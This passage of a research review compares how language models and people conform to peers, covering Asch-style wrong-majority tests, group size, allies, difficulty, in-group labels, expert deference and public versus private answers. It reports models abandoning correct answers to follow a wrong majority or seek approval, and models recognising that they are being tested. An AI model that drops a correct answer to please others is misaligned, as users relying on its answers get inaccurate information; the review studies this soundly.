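A fair comparison requires giving people and models the same advice and calculating the same measure for both. Pohl and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Rieger and Roesler that did this with numerical estimates. The models moved towards the advice far more readily than people, varied less among themselves and rarely kept their first estimate. Together with the Reddit experiment, this makes the frequency of changes the best-supported difference between models and people. The evidence on the size of changes is mixed, because when the models in the Reddit experiment changed their answers, they moved less than people did.

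Okada, Garg and colleagues got a different result in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (November 2026). They compared 764 people with 800 simulated participants, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, in a foraging game. Players chose one of nine locations. Locations further out offered more reward but a greater risk of attack by a predator. After 120 trials alone, each player spent 60 trials with a partner, and the pair foraged at the midpoint between their two choices.

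Both people and models moved towards their partners. To measure how much the partner mattered, the researchers fitted a mathematical model of each player's choices that included a weight on the partner's outcome. This weight averaged 0.34 for people and 0.21 for the language model, and it was zero or negative for 42 per cent of the simulated players. The weight doesn't measure the fraction of a gap that a player covers, so neither average can be compared with Bailey and colleagues' 0.39.

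Okada and colleagues also measured how players adjusted from one trial to the next. In a regression, the coefficient on distance from the partner was −0.371 for people and −0.076 for the models. A more negative coefficient means a stronger move towards the partner. People also responded when their partner had just moved towards them, while the models showed no detectable response.

Part of the difference in the first coefficient may be noise. A player who happens to choose an unusually bold location is further from a cautious partner, and will probably return to a more normal location next time whether or not the partner influences them. This would inflate the coefficient more for people if their choices varied more from trial to trial. The models had personas that set their attitude to risk, and the researchers acknowledge that these personas may have made the models more predictable than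 people.

Llama 3.3 70B was also in the election experiment, where its correlation was higher than people's. The same model can therefore seem more or less open to influence than people, depending on the task and the measure. In the election experiment, its persona didn't specify an opinion on the statement, and its neighbours gave written reasons. In the foraging game, the persona stated an attitude to what the partners had to agree on, and the model could see a partner's view only through their choices. Repeating the game with weaker personas, and with partners who explained their choices, would help show which of these differences matters.

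## Do models give in to a wrong majority as often as people?

Models probably give in less often than people when the question has a right answer and they can answer correctly on their own. In a September 2026 experiment modelled on Asch's, 12 language models followed a unanimous wrong majority in 13.3 per cent of trials on average, less than half the usual human rate. In the earlier election experiment, however, 11 of the 12 models tested had seemed more conformist than people.

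### Why a model has to answer alone first

A model's conformity rate is the share of trials in which it switches from its own correct answer to the group's wrong one. Asch didn't need to ask each person to answer alone first, because people rarely misjudge his lines, but language models get many questions wrong even when asked alone. If a model would have chosen B anyway, choosing B after seven peers did doesn't show conformity.

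Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, therefore had each model answer every question alone, and kept only the questions it got right. They then asked the same question in a new prompt, which listed the answers of seven other participants, all choosing the same wrong option. The model couldn't see its earlier answer. The measure is

conformity rate = trials answered with the majority's wrong answer / all trials on questions the model had solved alone

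A different wrong answer counts as a trial but not as conformity.

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 questions alone. When seven peers give the same wrong answer, it keeps the right answer on 68 of those 80, adopts the peers' answer on 8 and gives a different wrong answer on 4. Its conformity rate is 8/80, or 10 per cent. It also gives the peers' answer on 12 of the 20 questions it couldn't solve alone. A researcher who didn't first test the model alone would count 20 conforming answers in 100 and report a rate of 20 per cent.

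This filter doesn't catch lucky guesses. A model that guesses among three lines will be right a third of the time, and it may guess differently once the prompt contains seven extra lines of text, regardless of their content. A further control would be to ask again with extra text that favours no answer. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, ran two such controls on six small models. The models abandoned 10.3 per cent of their correct answers when the prompt merely told them to double-check, and 19.7 per cent after six neutral reminders, such as one to review the question carefully. These results suggest that some apparent conformity is instability, but subtracting them from the 13.3 per cent would be misleading, because they include every kind of wrong answer and because a request to double-check hints at a mistake.

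### What Soffer and colleagues found

The 12 open-weight models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks were a text version of Asch's line-judging task, five sets of exam questions and three sets of logic puzzles. In one version of the experiment the models had to answer with only a letter, and in another they had to explain their reasoning first.

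| | Letter only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Models that solve at least 70% of questions alone | 10.4% (6 models) | 5.5% (8 models) |

Written reasoning halved the average rate. The second row covers a partly different set of models, because more models reached 70 per cent when they could reason.

Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the 12 models, raises the average considerably. Its conformity rate without reasoning was 40.8 per cent, and no other model exceeded 16.9 per cent. The average for the other 11 models is about 10.8 per cent.

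Llama 3.2 3B also had the highest social influence correlation among the digital twins in the election experiment, but the choice of models can't explain why the two experiments had different results. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 4B were used in both. As twins, they had significantly higher correlations than people, but here they conformed at about half the human rate or less.

### How good is the comparison with people?

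Soffer and colleagues use a human rate of 32 per cent, from Asch's first report in 1951. The averages in his 1955 article, Franzen and Mader's replication and Bond and Smith's review range from 29 to 37 per cent, all well above the models' average.

However, most of those people spoke their answers aloud in front of the group. Nothing in the models' prompt suggests that the other participants will learn the model's answer or react to it, so people who answered in private may be the fairer comparison. Their conformity rate was 12.5 per cent in one of Asch's experiments and about 25 per cent among Deutsch and Gerard's students, who sat behind partitions. The models conform about as often as the people who answered privately in Asch's experiment, and about half as often as Deutsch and Gerard's students.

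The text version of the line task also differs from the one people did. The researchers drew each line as a row of equals signs, four for every unit of length, and the smaller models were bad at comparing them. Answering alone, models with up to 4 billion parameters got 48 per cent right, not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing, while those with at least 27 billion got 96 per cent right. Five models gave in more often than people, who did so 32 per cent of the time, and all five had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The models that resisted the majority were those that could compare the lines about as reliably as people can.

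Whichever human figure is used for comparison, the experiments differ in other ways. Asch's students sat through 18 rounds with the same people and could grow more anxious or suspicious, while each of the model's trials started afresh. The students also heard several people contradict what they saw, whereas the models read seven letters. If models conform at a low rate, this may be partly because reading seven letters puts little pressure on them.

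### Why the rating studies point the other way

Wrong-majority experiments use only questions that the model can answer, so the model has good reason to ignore its peers. A digital twin had no such reason, because knowing whether a statement was true wasn't enough to determine how strongly a particular American believed it. The neighbours' ratings were therefore a natural guide.

Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) provide some evidence for this explanation in *Herd Behavior*, because they tested one model, GPT-4o-mini, on both factual and opinion questions. The model answered, read that one other agent preferred a different option, and answered again. It changed 9 per cent of its answers on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, 58 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 61 and 69 per cent on two sets of opinion-survey questions. The model's confidence in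 its first answer therefore seems to matter more than whether the question is about fact or opinion.

Multiple-choice questions can also miss peer influence that is too weak to change the answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 95 per cent alone and 60 per cent after reading its peers' answers. At temperature 0 it picks the right answer both times, so its conformity rate is zero even though the peers affected it. On a five-point scale at a temperature of 1.2, a similar shift would often appear as a changed rating. Peers could therefore influence models more easily than people and still be less likely to make them choose a plainly wrong answer.

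### The same question, a hundred times

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou designed an experiment to detect such shifts (*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, October 2026). They tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ten sentences, each with a missing word. In one, a student called Anna "couldn't shake the feeling of" something when she saw trigonometry problems in her exam.

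Each model first filled in the blank 100 times, in separate chats. The researchers counted any word that appeared at least five times as one of the model's preferred words. They also had another model suggest three words that the tested model had never written, each at a different distance in meaning from its favourite. For Anna's feeling, the favourite of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol was "dread", and the suggestions were "anxiety", "unease" and "excitement".

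The model then answered a multiple-choice question 100 times alone. Two of the four options were the words under comparison and the other two were fillers with a distant meaning. It answered the question another 100 times after reading that a number of other participants had all chosen the less popular word of the pair. The conformity shift is

conformity shift = share choosing the group's word after seeing the group − share choosing it alone

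When GPT-6 Sol was offered "dread" and "anxiety" and answered alone, it never chose "anxiety". It chose "anxiety" 22 times in 100 after one other participant had done so, 66 times after two, 96 times after five and 68 times after ten. It never chose "excitement", no matter how many participants had chosen it.

The averages over all models and sentences follow the same pattern.

| Word chosen by ten other participants | Average conformity shift |
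|---|---|
| Another of the model's own preferred words | 49 points |
| A word near in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| A word moderately near in meaning | 24 points |
| A word with a distant meaning | 0 points |

When ten participants chose another of a model's own preferred words, the model's shift towards that word ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In rare cases, a model moved away from the group. One described a nearly empty gallery as "deserted" 43 times in 100 when alone, but only twice after ten participants had chosen that word.

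A researcher can ask a model the same question a hundred times and get independent answers, but a person would remember the question. The hundred answers show whether the model was certain or nearly indifferent, which a single answer from a person can't show. They also let the researcher test for influence on one question without assuming that different questions are alike. The margin of error on a share from 100 trials is at most about 10 points, so shifts of 49 points are easy to detect.

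Repeated sampling doesn't remove every artefact. The researchers picked the group's word because the model had chosen it less often when answering alone, which can cause regression to the mean. If a model were equally likely to choose either word, the less popular one would get about 46 choices in the first 100 trials and about 50 in the next 100, a rise of 4 points without any influence from the group. That is far too small to explain the main results.

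The shift also can't exceed the gap between 100% and the rate at which the model chooses the word alone. GPT-6 Sol chose "isolation" over "loneliness" 41 times in 100 when asked alone and every time after ten participants had chosen it, so the shift was 59 points, the largest possible. Preferred words usually have less room to rise than words the model never wrote, which makes their larger average shift more striking.

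The 49 points can't be compared with Asch's 36.8 per cent conformity rate, because "anxiety" is a good answer, and a person who switched to it after hearing ten others would hardly be making a mistake. The distant words are the closest match to Asch's wrong lines, because they plainly don't fit the model's interpretation of the sentence. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found no significant increase on any of the 60 questions that paired such a word with the model's top choice. This agrees with the low rates that Soffer and colleagues found in older, mostly smaller models, but ten sentences of one type are a narrow basis for any general claim.

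### Does the experiment create the conformity?

Some researchers suspect that prompts like these produce the behaviour they are supposed to measure. *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about simulated societies in general. The name stands for six requirements: agents should have distinct profiles, interact with each other and keep a memory, the prompt should control them as little as possible, the agents should not know what the experiment is about, and the researchers should check the results against real human behaviour. The first version of the paper reviewed 41 papers, and a 2026 revision covers 576 studies from 350 papers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues also reran five experiments in a form that met their requirements, including the herd-behaviour study by Cho and colleagues.

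In the original study, Cho and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini a sentence such as "Agent A thinks the answer is B". They invented the agent and chose its answer. They then measured the flip rate, the share of questions on which the model changed its answer in any direction. Across six sets of questions, the flip rate averaged 48 per cent when the agent favoured the model's second choice and 29 per cent when it favoured the option the model considered least likely. When the agent agreed with the model, the rate was 3 per cent, so random changes explain little of the effect.

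They concluded that models follow others most when they are unsure of themselves and see their peers as confident. However, the measure of a peer's confidence was the probability the model itself had given to the peer's answer, so the finding mostly means that a model switches easily between two answers it considers about equally likely. In further tests, the prompt gave several agents' views at once, for example by stating how many agents supported each option.

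Zhou and colleagues object that this experiment involves no interaction. In their rerun, the model talked with other agents. The researchers told these agents which answer to favour but never told the model what the others thought, so it had to infer this from a four-turn conversation. GPT-4o-mini was substantially less likely to change its answer in this setup. In the revised paper, they write that effects reported in earlier studies, including herd effects, "frequently evaporate or reverse" under their requirements.

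The rerun is weaker evidence than this suggests, because it changed several things at once. A model that has to infer its peers' opinions from a conversation may misread them, or be less swayed by them than by a flat statement. The revised rerun also counted only changes to the answer the peers favoured, whereas Cho and colleagues counted any change. It used only two of the six collections, and 91 per cent of its questions came from one with a low original flip rate. With that mixture, the original flip rate for the model's second choice would be about 20 per cent, not 48 per cent.

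The objection about interaction also doesn't apply to all of the original study. In their last experiment, Cho and colleagues had five copies of the model answer a question, then showed each copy the answers the other four had actually given and let it revise its own. On questions where the model had been fairly unsure, the copies changed 55 per cent of their answers to exam questions and 44 per cent of their answers to opinion questions. The copies saw each other's answers only once and did not discuss them.

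### Do models recognise the experiment?

Descriptions of Asch's famous design are common in the text that models learn from. When Zhou and colleagues showed five models the instructions from the herd-behaviour study and asked what the experiment was about, all five identified it as a test of conformity or herd effects. Across the papers in the first version of the audit, GPT-4o and Qwen3 recognised the experiment in 53.1 per cent of cases, and in the revision the recognition rate was 65.2 per cent. The auditors compare this to people who guess what a psychologist hopes to find and behave accordingly. Asch had the same worry about the early opinion studies.

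A model may recognise an experiment when asked about it, but that knowledge may not affect its choice when it has to reply with one letter. Recognition could also make a model more likely to resist the majority, because the usual moral of Asch's experiment is that the group was wrong. The line task in Soffer and colleagues' experiment is about as recognisable as such a task can be, and the large models mostly resisted the majority.

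A result from Cho and colleagues makes the auditors' explanation less likely, at least for GPT-4o-mini. They told some copies of the model to be agreeable and others to be stubborn. Both groups changed 55 per cent of their answers to exam questions, and the stubborn copies changed slightly more of their answers to opinion questions than the agreeable ones did. If explicitly telling the model to be agreeable has no effect, its vague guess about what the researchers expect probably has little effect either.

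Other prompts steer the model much more openly. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents who privately opposed a policy joined a group discussion and were told to share their thoughts "while fitting in". GPT-4o-mini conformed in 55 to 65 per cent of cases. This instruction makes sense in a simulation of people who want to fit in, but the resulting rate doesn't show how readily a model conforms without being told to.

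Cho and colleagues don't seem to have replied to the audit in print. Soffer and colleagues come closest to a reply in their defence of invented peers. They point out that the answers of Asch's confederates were also fixed in advance. With real peers, the pressure would vary from trial to trial and from model to model, so a researcher couldn't tell whether two models differed in conformity or had met different groups. A language model also receives everything as text, so it can't distinguish a live peer's answer from a scripted one if the words are the same.

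That defence is convincing if the question is only whether a model abandons a correct answer after reading that others disagree. It doesn't show that the model would do the same in a real discussion, where the words would be different. The revised audit makes a similar distinction by exempting studies of how groups of machines behave, if those groups aren't meant to mirror people. Cho and colleagues' study arguably falls under this exemption because they mainly wanted to know how models influence each other when they work together, but the exemption wouldn't cover a claim that models conform as people do.

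### The same answer without any peers

Hu and Qu raise the more serious challenge by testing whether models give in to a repeated wrong answer when no peers are mentioned. In one condition, the model read six lines of the form "Person 1: The answer is B". In another, it read "The answer is B" six times, with no speaker. The models abandoned 57.4 per cent of their correct answers in the first condition and 66.5 per cent in the second. They abandoned only 15.2 per cent when the six lines named an option that didn't exist, so they weren't just reacting to extra text.

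A model might take a line without a speaker as the user's own opinion. Hu and Qu tested related possibilities by placing the wrong answer inside other kinds of text. Even when it appeared in a corrupted computer log, the models abandoned 67.7 per cent of their correct answers. They seem to treat a repeated answer as evidence almost regardless of where it comes from.

These rates are far above those of Soffer and colleagues, although three of the six models were tested in both experiments. Hu and Qu counted every wrong answer, showed the model its first answer, and repeated a full sentence instead of a letter. They also usually chose the model's most likely wrong answer, but this explains little of the gap, because a randomly chosen wrong answer still produced a rate of 60.7 per cent without a speaker. The main cause is unclear, but the wording and layout of a prompt can evidently change the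 rate by more than the difference between 13.3 per cent for models and 32 per cent for people.

Neither Soffer and colleagues nor Rajasekaran and Vasileiou included a condition that repeated the answer without attributing it to speakers. The models they tested may have moved towards the peers' answer because peers gave it, or because it appeared in the prompt seven or ten times.

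## Do the same conditions raise and lower conformity in models and people?

Some conditions do. Models, like people, conform more when a question is hard and when the others are experts or belong to their own group. But a single ally barely helps most models resist a wrong majority, though it is enough for most people.

Comparing how conformity changes with conditions is a better test of whether models resemble people than comparing overall rates. Suppose people follow a wrong majority in 35 per cent of trials when it is unanimous and in 5 per cent when one member dissents, while a model follows it in 20 per cent of trials either way. If half the trials include a dissenter, both average 20 per cent. But anyone who used the model to predict how a dissenter would affect a meeting would wrongly expect no effect.

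Patterns also depend less on the exact procedure than conformity rates do. The wording of a prompt can change a model's conformity rate enormously, but a researcher who changes one sentence and keeps the rest can attribute the difference to that sentence. Models often start from a lower rate than people, and a rate of 13 per cent can't fall by 26 points, so it is usually fairer to compare proportional changes than changes in percentage points.

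### Group size

Asch varied the number of confederates from one to 15. Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016) reports that one confederate produced almost no conformity, two produced 13.6 per cent and three produced 31.8 per cent. Larger groups added little. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong compares this to switching on lights in a dark room, where the first light makes more difference than the fourth. One reason it gives is that people soon see the others as a single group instead of as individuals with their own opinions.

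Social impact theory, which the psychologist Bibb Latané set out in 1981, tries to capture this. It holds that the influence on a person depends on how many people exert it, how strong they are (for example, in authority or expertise) and how immediate they are, meaning how close in space, time or social ties. For group size, Latané proposed

impact = *s* × *N*ᵗ

where *N* is the number of people, *s* reflects the situation, and *t* is less than 1, so that each extra person adds less than the one before. If *t* is 0.5, four people have twice the impact of one, and nine have three times the impact. Asch's figures fit this only loosely, because his third confederate added more than his second, and because the formula never levels off completely.

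*Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) tested the theory on 12 models that accept images. The models had to say which of two lines, colours or boxes of dots matched a reference. The researchers used only images on which a model was certain of the right answer when alone, then added up to ten wrong answers from other participants. In most models, the probability of a wrong answer rose with the size of the group, with little or no levelling off, and in some it came close to 100 per cent. Only a few of the larger models levelled off at three or four other participants, as people do.

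Bellina and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their results agree with social impact theory. This is true only because they use a very general version of the theory, in which conformity is some unspecified function of number, strength and immediacy. A steady rise fits that version as well as a plateau does, so the agreement doesn't show that models respond to group size as people do.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, also found that conformity rose as they increased the number of confederates from one to nine. When the confederates gave randomly chosen wrong answers instead of a unanimous one, adding more of them made little difference, so the rise came from the agreement between the answers, not the extra text. But a unanimous group also repeats the same answer, and Hu and Qu found that repetition has just as much effect without any speakers.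 A program that only counted how often each answer appears would show a similar rise, so the rise is weak evidence of social influence.

The newest models may be closer to people in this respect. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six of them and found that conformity rose with the number of other participants up to five, then changed little.

### One ally

People conform much less when they have a single ally. In Asch's experiment, conformity fell from about 32 per cent to 5.5 per cent when one confederate gave the right answer.

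Soffer and colleagues repeated this with their 12 models by having one of the seven peers give the right answer. The average conformity rate rose from 13.3 to 14.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five models conformed more with an ally, including Qwen2.5 7B, whose rate rose by 9.6 points. The four largest models conformed less, but by no more than 3.5 points.

They then increased the number of allies in eight of their nine tasks. The table gives the average conformity rate by model size (in billions of parameters).

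| Peers giving the right answer | 3–4 billion | 7–14 billion | 27–72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 of 7 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 of 7 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 of 7 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 of 7 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The small and medium models mostly kept following the wrong answer until it was about to lose its majority. The large models responded sooner, but the first ally reduced their conformity by only about 15 per cent.

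Someone who treated the peers' answers as votes would behave roughly this way. Six votes against one are still strong evidence, so one ally should make little difference. People respond much more strongly to an ally, which suggests that the ally does more for them than add a vote, perhaps by showing that it is acceptable to disagree. The ally experiment is therefore some of the best evidence that people and models conform for different reasons.

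Results from Bellina and colleagues seem to contradict this. In Qwen2.5 32B, conformity fell markedly when two of the ten confederates (20 per cent) were right, and almost vanished when half were. But two allies also cut conformity by about 40 per cent in the large models that Soffer and colleagues tested, and a model that only counted votes would also stop conforming when the votes were equal.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) report in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* that an ally can even raise conformity, though their design makes this hard to compare with Asch's. They placed a model with six other agents who had answered several questions together. In the "trust" version, the agents were right in the earlier rounds and wrong in the last. In the "doubt" version, they were wrong in the earlier rounds and right in the last. In both versions, the researchers measured how often the model got wrong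 a question it had answered correctly alone.

This rate fell from 69.9 to 32.6 per cent for Llama 3 70B when the majority shrank from six agents to three. Weng and colleagues treat the fall as evidence that a smaller majority exerts less pressure. However, the figures come from the doubt version, in which the group's last answer was correct, so the model erred by rejecting that answer, which is closer to the opposite of conformity.

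For Qwen2 72B, the rate rose from 30.0 to 39.9 per cent when one of the six agents broke away. Weng and colleagues attribute this result to the trust version, but the starting value matches their main result for the doubt version, not the trust version (30.5 per cent). Even if they are right, the ally had been wrong in all the earlier rounds, so the model had a reason to ignore it that Asch's participants did not have. The results of Soffer and colleagues are therefore much better evidence.

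An ally can reduce conformity even when the ally is also wrong. When Zhu and colleagues added a confederate who gave a different wrong answer from the majority, the models conformed less, especially the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which had been the most conformist. The effect was just as strong on opinion questions. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with a 1969 study by Allen and Levine, in which dissent reduced people's conformity on factual questions but had less effect on matters of opinion.

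### Difficulty and confidence

People follow others more when they find a question hard. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Morgan and colleagues in which people adopted others' solutions more often on difficult trials.

Models also conform more when questions are harder. Zhu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on exam questions in 57 subjects and found a correlation of −0.777 between its accuracy in a subject and its conformity there. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly alone, but more of those correct answers would be lucky guesses in hard subjects. If a model either knows the answer or guesses among four options, a score of 85 per cent means that it knows 80 per cent and guesses another 5 per cent correctly, so about one correct answer in 17 is luck. A score of 40 per cent means that it knows only 20 per cent, so half its correct answers are luck. Part of the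 correlation may therefore reflect the model following the group when it did not know the answer.

That would still be a reasonable way to behave, and a more direct test supports the same conclusion. Zhu and colleagues found that models had been more confident in their original answers to questions on which they never conformed than to questions on which they conformed at least once.

Soffer and colleagues similarly found that models tended to conform more on harder tasks. For each model, they ranked the nine tasks by how badly the other 11 models did on them, then correlated this ranking with the model's conformity. The correlation averaged 0.48. Larger models solved far more questions alone, which probably explains why they tended to resist the majority better.

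Bellina and colleagues controlled difficulty precisely by making two colours more or less alike. In Qwen2.5 32B, the correlation between difficulty and conformity was 0.97. They also report that a model's confidence had no consistent effect on conformity once they took difficulty into account, which seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' findings.

The conflict is probably due to how they measured confidence. They used the model's raw score for the right answer, but a model's probability of choosing an option depends on how far its score exceeds the other option's score. If the right answer scores 20, the model is nearly certain to choose it when the wrong answer scores 10, but has only a 50% chance of choosing it when the wrong answer also scores 20. They had also excluded every image on which the model was noticeably unsure, which left little variation in confidence to study.

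Of all the conditions, difficulty most clearly affects conformity in the same way in people and models. This similarity is also the least surprising, because informational influence alone would produce it.

### Who the others are

People conform far more to members of their own group than to outsiders. In *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, 1990), participants who answered in public gave an obviously wrong answer 58 per cent of the time when it came from their own group, and 8 per cent when it came from another group.

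Soffer and colleagues based an experiment on this one. They told each model which group it belonged to and labelled the seven peers as members of the same group or a different one. One version used arbitrary groups called Blue and Green. Another contrasted AI assistants with humans, and a third contrasted the model's own family, such as Llama, with GPT models.

| Participants | Wrong answer from own group | Wrong answer from other group |
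|---|---|---|
| People (Abrams and colleagues) | 58% | 8% |
| Models, Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Models, own family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Models, AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Models, average of the three | 16.7% | 7.6% |

Group membership affects conformity in the same direction in models and people, but the effect is much weaker in models. People followed their own group about seven times as often as the other group, and models did so about twice as often. Without group labels, models conformed 13.3 per cent of the time, so labelling peers as members of another group lowered conformity more than labelling them as members of the same group raised it.

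The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because only the people answered in public. Abrams and colleagues found signs that answering in public moved participants closer to their own group and further from the other. Participants also reported more uncertainty when members of their own group contradicted them, which suggests that group membership affects what people take as evidence as well as whose approval they want.

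When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the rates were 8.1 per cent for their own group and 5.6 per cent for the other. Neither differed significantly from the 6.7 per cent without labels, and Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning neutralises the effect. But in their direct comparison the two rates still differ significantly (*p* = 0.001), so it is more accurate to say that reasoning weakens the effect.

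Group labels also changed the effect of an ally. When six members of the model's own group gave a wrong answer and one outsider gave the right one, conformity rose to 21.4 per cent, from 16.7 per cent with no ally. Perhaps the outsider draws attention to a group boundary that doesn't matter when all the peers have the same label. In the version with AI and human groups, this means a model became slightly more likely to side with mistaken AI assistants after a human contradicted them.

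### Experts, friends and other models

The wording seems to determine whether models prefer answers from humans or from other AI systems. Soffer and colleagues told the model that it was an AI assistant and that some of the others were AI assistants "like you", and it followed AI assistants more. Bellina and colleagues described the other participants only as chatbots, scientists, judges, police officers or children. Models conformed more to the scientists, judges and police officers, and less to the children and chatbots. Authority raised conformity by about 15 per cent on average.

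Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, separated being human from being an expert. They gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them that up to nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. The answer was right half the time whoever gave it. When nine others were wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer at these rates:

| Type of question | Nine experts | Nine language models |
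|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

The rates for friends were within about two percentage points of those for other language models, so the difference for experts came from their expertise, not from their being human. The rates overstate conformity because they include questions that the models got wrong when answering alone, which was common for the moral judgments. The differences between experts and other models are more reliable because the questions were the same for both.

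In a second experiment, one human and one language model disagreed. The tested models rarely changed their answers. When they did, they sided with a human expert in 81 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the type of question, and with a friend in only 28 to 40 per cent.

Bailey and colleagues found in their review that people also give more weight to advisers who seem good. It usually makes sense to listen to experts, so models and people could share this tendency without any social motive. Neither the models nor most of the people in such experiments could check that the experts existed.

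### When the others can see the answer

None of these conditions clearly separates informational from normative influence, so some researchers have compared models' public and private answers, as Deutsch and Gerard did with people.

Bellina and colleagues told models either that the other participants would see their answer or that it would stay private. They used 100 wordings of each message, so the result doesn't depend on one phrase. Most models conformed significantly more when told that others would see their answer.

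In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) used a question with no right answer. They told each of six models that it was in a meeting of 20 people who had to vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. They might also tell the model that it privately preferred the apple and that several others it had asked all preferred the banana. The model then voted. The conformity rate was the share of 120 votes that went to the others' fruit. The researchers also swapped the fruits to cancel out any general preference for one of them.

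They changed a sentence or two at a time:

| Change to the scene | Models that conformed more |
|---|---|
| Everyone can see each person's vote, instead of a secret ballot | 4 of 6 |
| The vote counts towards a performance review | 5 of 6 |
| The others are regular colleagues, not strangers | 4 of 6 |
| The others have seen the room's wall colour and lighting | 5 of 6 |

The last change gives the others better information, so it tests informational influence. The other three should strengthen normative influence. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the open ballot but conformed much more when the vote counted towards a review. Llama 3.1 8B hardly reacted to any of the four changes. Llama 3.1 70B already voted with the others every time in the open ballot, so the prospect of working with them again couldn't raise its conformity rate further.

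The 120 votes are weaker evidence than they seem. Three of the models ran at a temperature of 0 and two at 0.1, so repeating the prompt mainly shows how a model responds to that exact wording. Bellina and colleagues used 100 wordings, so their result depends less on any one of them. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that many models conform more when told that others can see their answers.

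It is less clear that this makes models like people. Experiments on people have produced conflicting results about how much privacy matters, and nobody has yet run the fruit vote with people to compare the size of the effect.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text up to that point as a long list of numbers. Bito and colleagues also measured how these numbers changed in Llama 3.1 70B when the ballot was open rather than secret, and when peers were better informed rather than uninformed. The two changes pointed in different directions in roughly the first 25 layers, but became much more alike in the last five, where the model forms its output.

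They suggest that the two kinds of conformity may have different internal mechanisms. But one comparison was about ballots and the other about walls and lighting, and any two sentences on different subjects would probably change the early layers differently. A useful control would describe an open ballot in two unrelated ways and test whether those changes resemble each other more than either resembles the change from describing better-informed peers.

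### Following others further than the evidence justifies

In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculated how much a model should rely on others if its only goal were accuracy, and counted any additional reliance as a sign of normative influence.

Their task comes from economists' experiments on information cascades, in which people decide using a private clue and the decisions of others. In the legal version, a model had to judge whether a case would end in acquittal or conviction. It received a private clue and the opinions of one to three experts, and the prompt stated that the clue and each expert were right 55 per cent of the time. The accuracy was 66.7 per cent in the medical version and 70 per cent in the investment version.

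If a clue or an opinion is right with probability *q*, it should shift the log odds by ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)] towards the answer it supports. The researchers estimated how far nine models shifted as a multiple of this ideal amount, called the weight. A weight of 1 is ideal, and a higher weight means too much trust in the clue or opinion.

| Task | Accuracy | Own clue | Human advisers | AI advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
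| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In the medical and investment tasks, the models gave everything too little weight. In the legal task, they gave advisers about one and a half times the right weight. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models mainly treat others as sources of information, but that high uncertainty adds something like normative influence.

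The excess trust has a small effect in practice. Suppose a model's own clue points to acquittal and two experts say conviction. One expert cancels out the clue, so the model should be 55 per cent confident of a conviction. With the estimated weights, it would be about 61 per cent confident:

log odds = (2 × 1.55 − 0.81) × ln(0.55/0.45) = 2.29 × 0.20 = 0.46

Uncertainty may not be the cause. Each level of accuracy appeared in only one task, so the legal task also differed from the others in subject. A clue such as "lack of direct evidence" may also influence a model more or less than the stated 55 per cent would suggest.

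The advisers in this task never learned what the model decided, so a person or a model that relied on them too heavily would be misjudging evidence rather than seeking approval. The results therefore support informational influence much better than normative influence.

### Approval or imitation?

The main evidence for normative influence is therefore the public answers and the fruit vote. Both sets of results also fit a simpler explanation, that models imitate the people in the texts they learned from. A model doing this would vote for the banana in the open ballot because people in such scenes usually behave that way.

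Several researchers lean towards this reading. Soffer and colleagues argue that a model has no group to belong to and no reputation to protect, and that it probably learned to favour its own group from human writing. Bajaj and Tiganj regard deference to experts as a learned rule of thumb. Zhong and colleagues leave open whether models mimic human groupthink without a social motive or have learned during training that agreeable answers earn rewards.

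Two findings support imitation over learned agreeableness as the explanation for conformity in models. Zhu and colleagues found that all four models they tested conformed less after instruction tuning, the training that turns a program for continuing text into an assistant. If training to please users were the main source of conformity, the models should have conformed more. However, instruction tuning teaches many things at once, and these were small models from 2024. Soffer and colleagues argue that a general tendency to please can't explain why models agree less with an outside group than with unlabelled peers.

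Imitating human writing and seeking approval would lead to different behavior in some unusual situations. Researchers could tell a model that its colleagues admire people who vote against the group, and that everyone will see its vote. A model that sought approval should then dissent more in public than in private, while one that imitated the usual pattern in human writing might still conform. The test isn't perfect, because human writing also describes groups that admire rebels, so an imitating model could dissent too.

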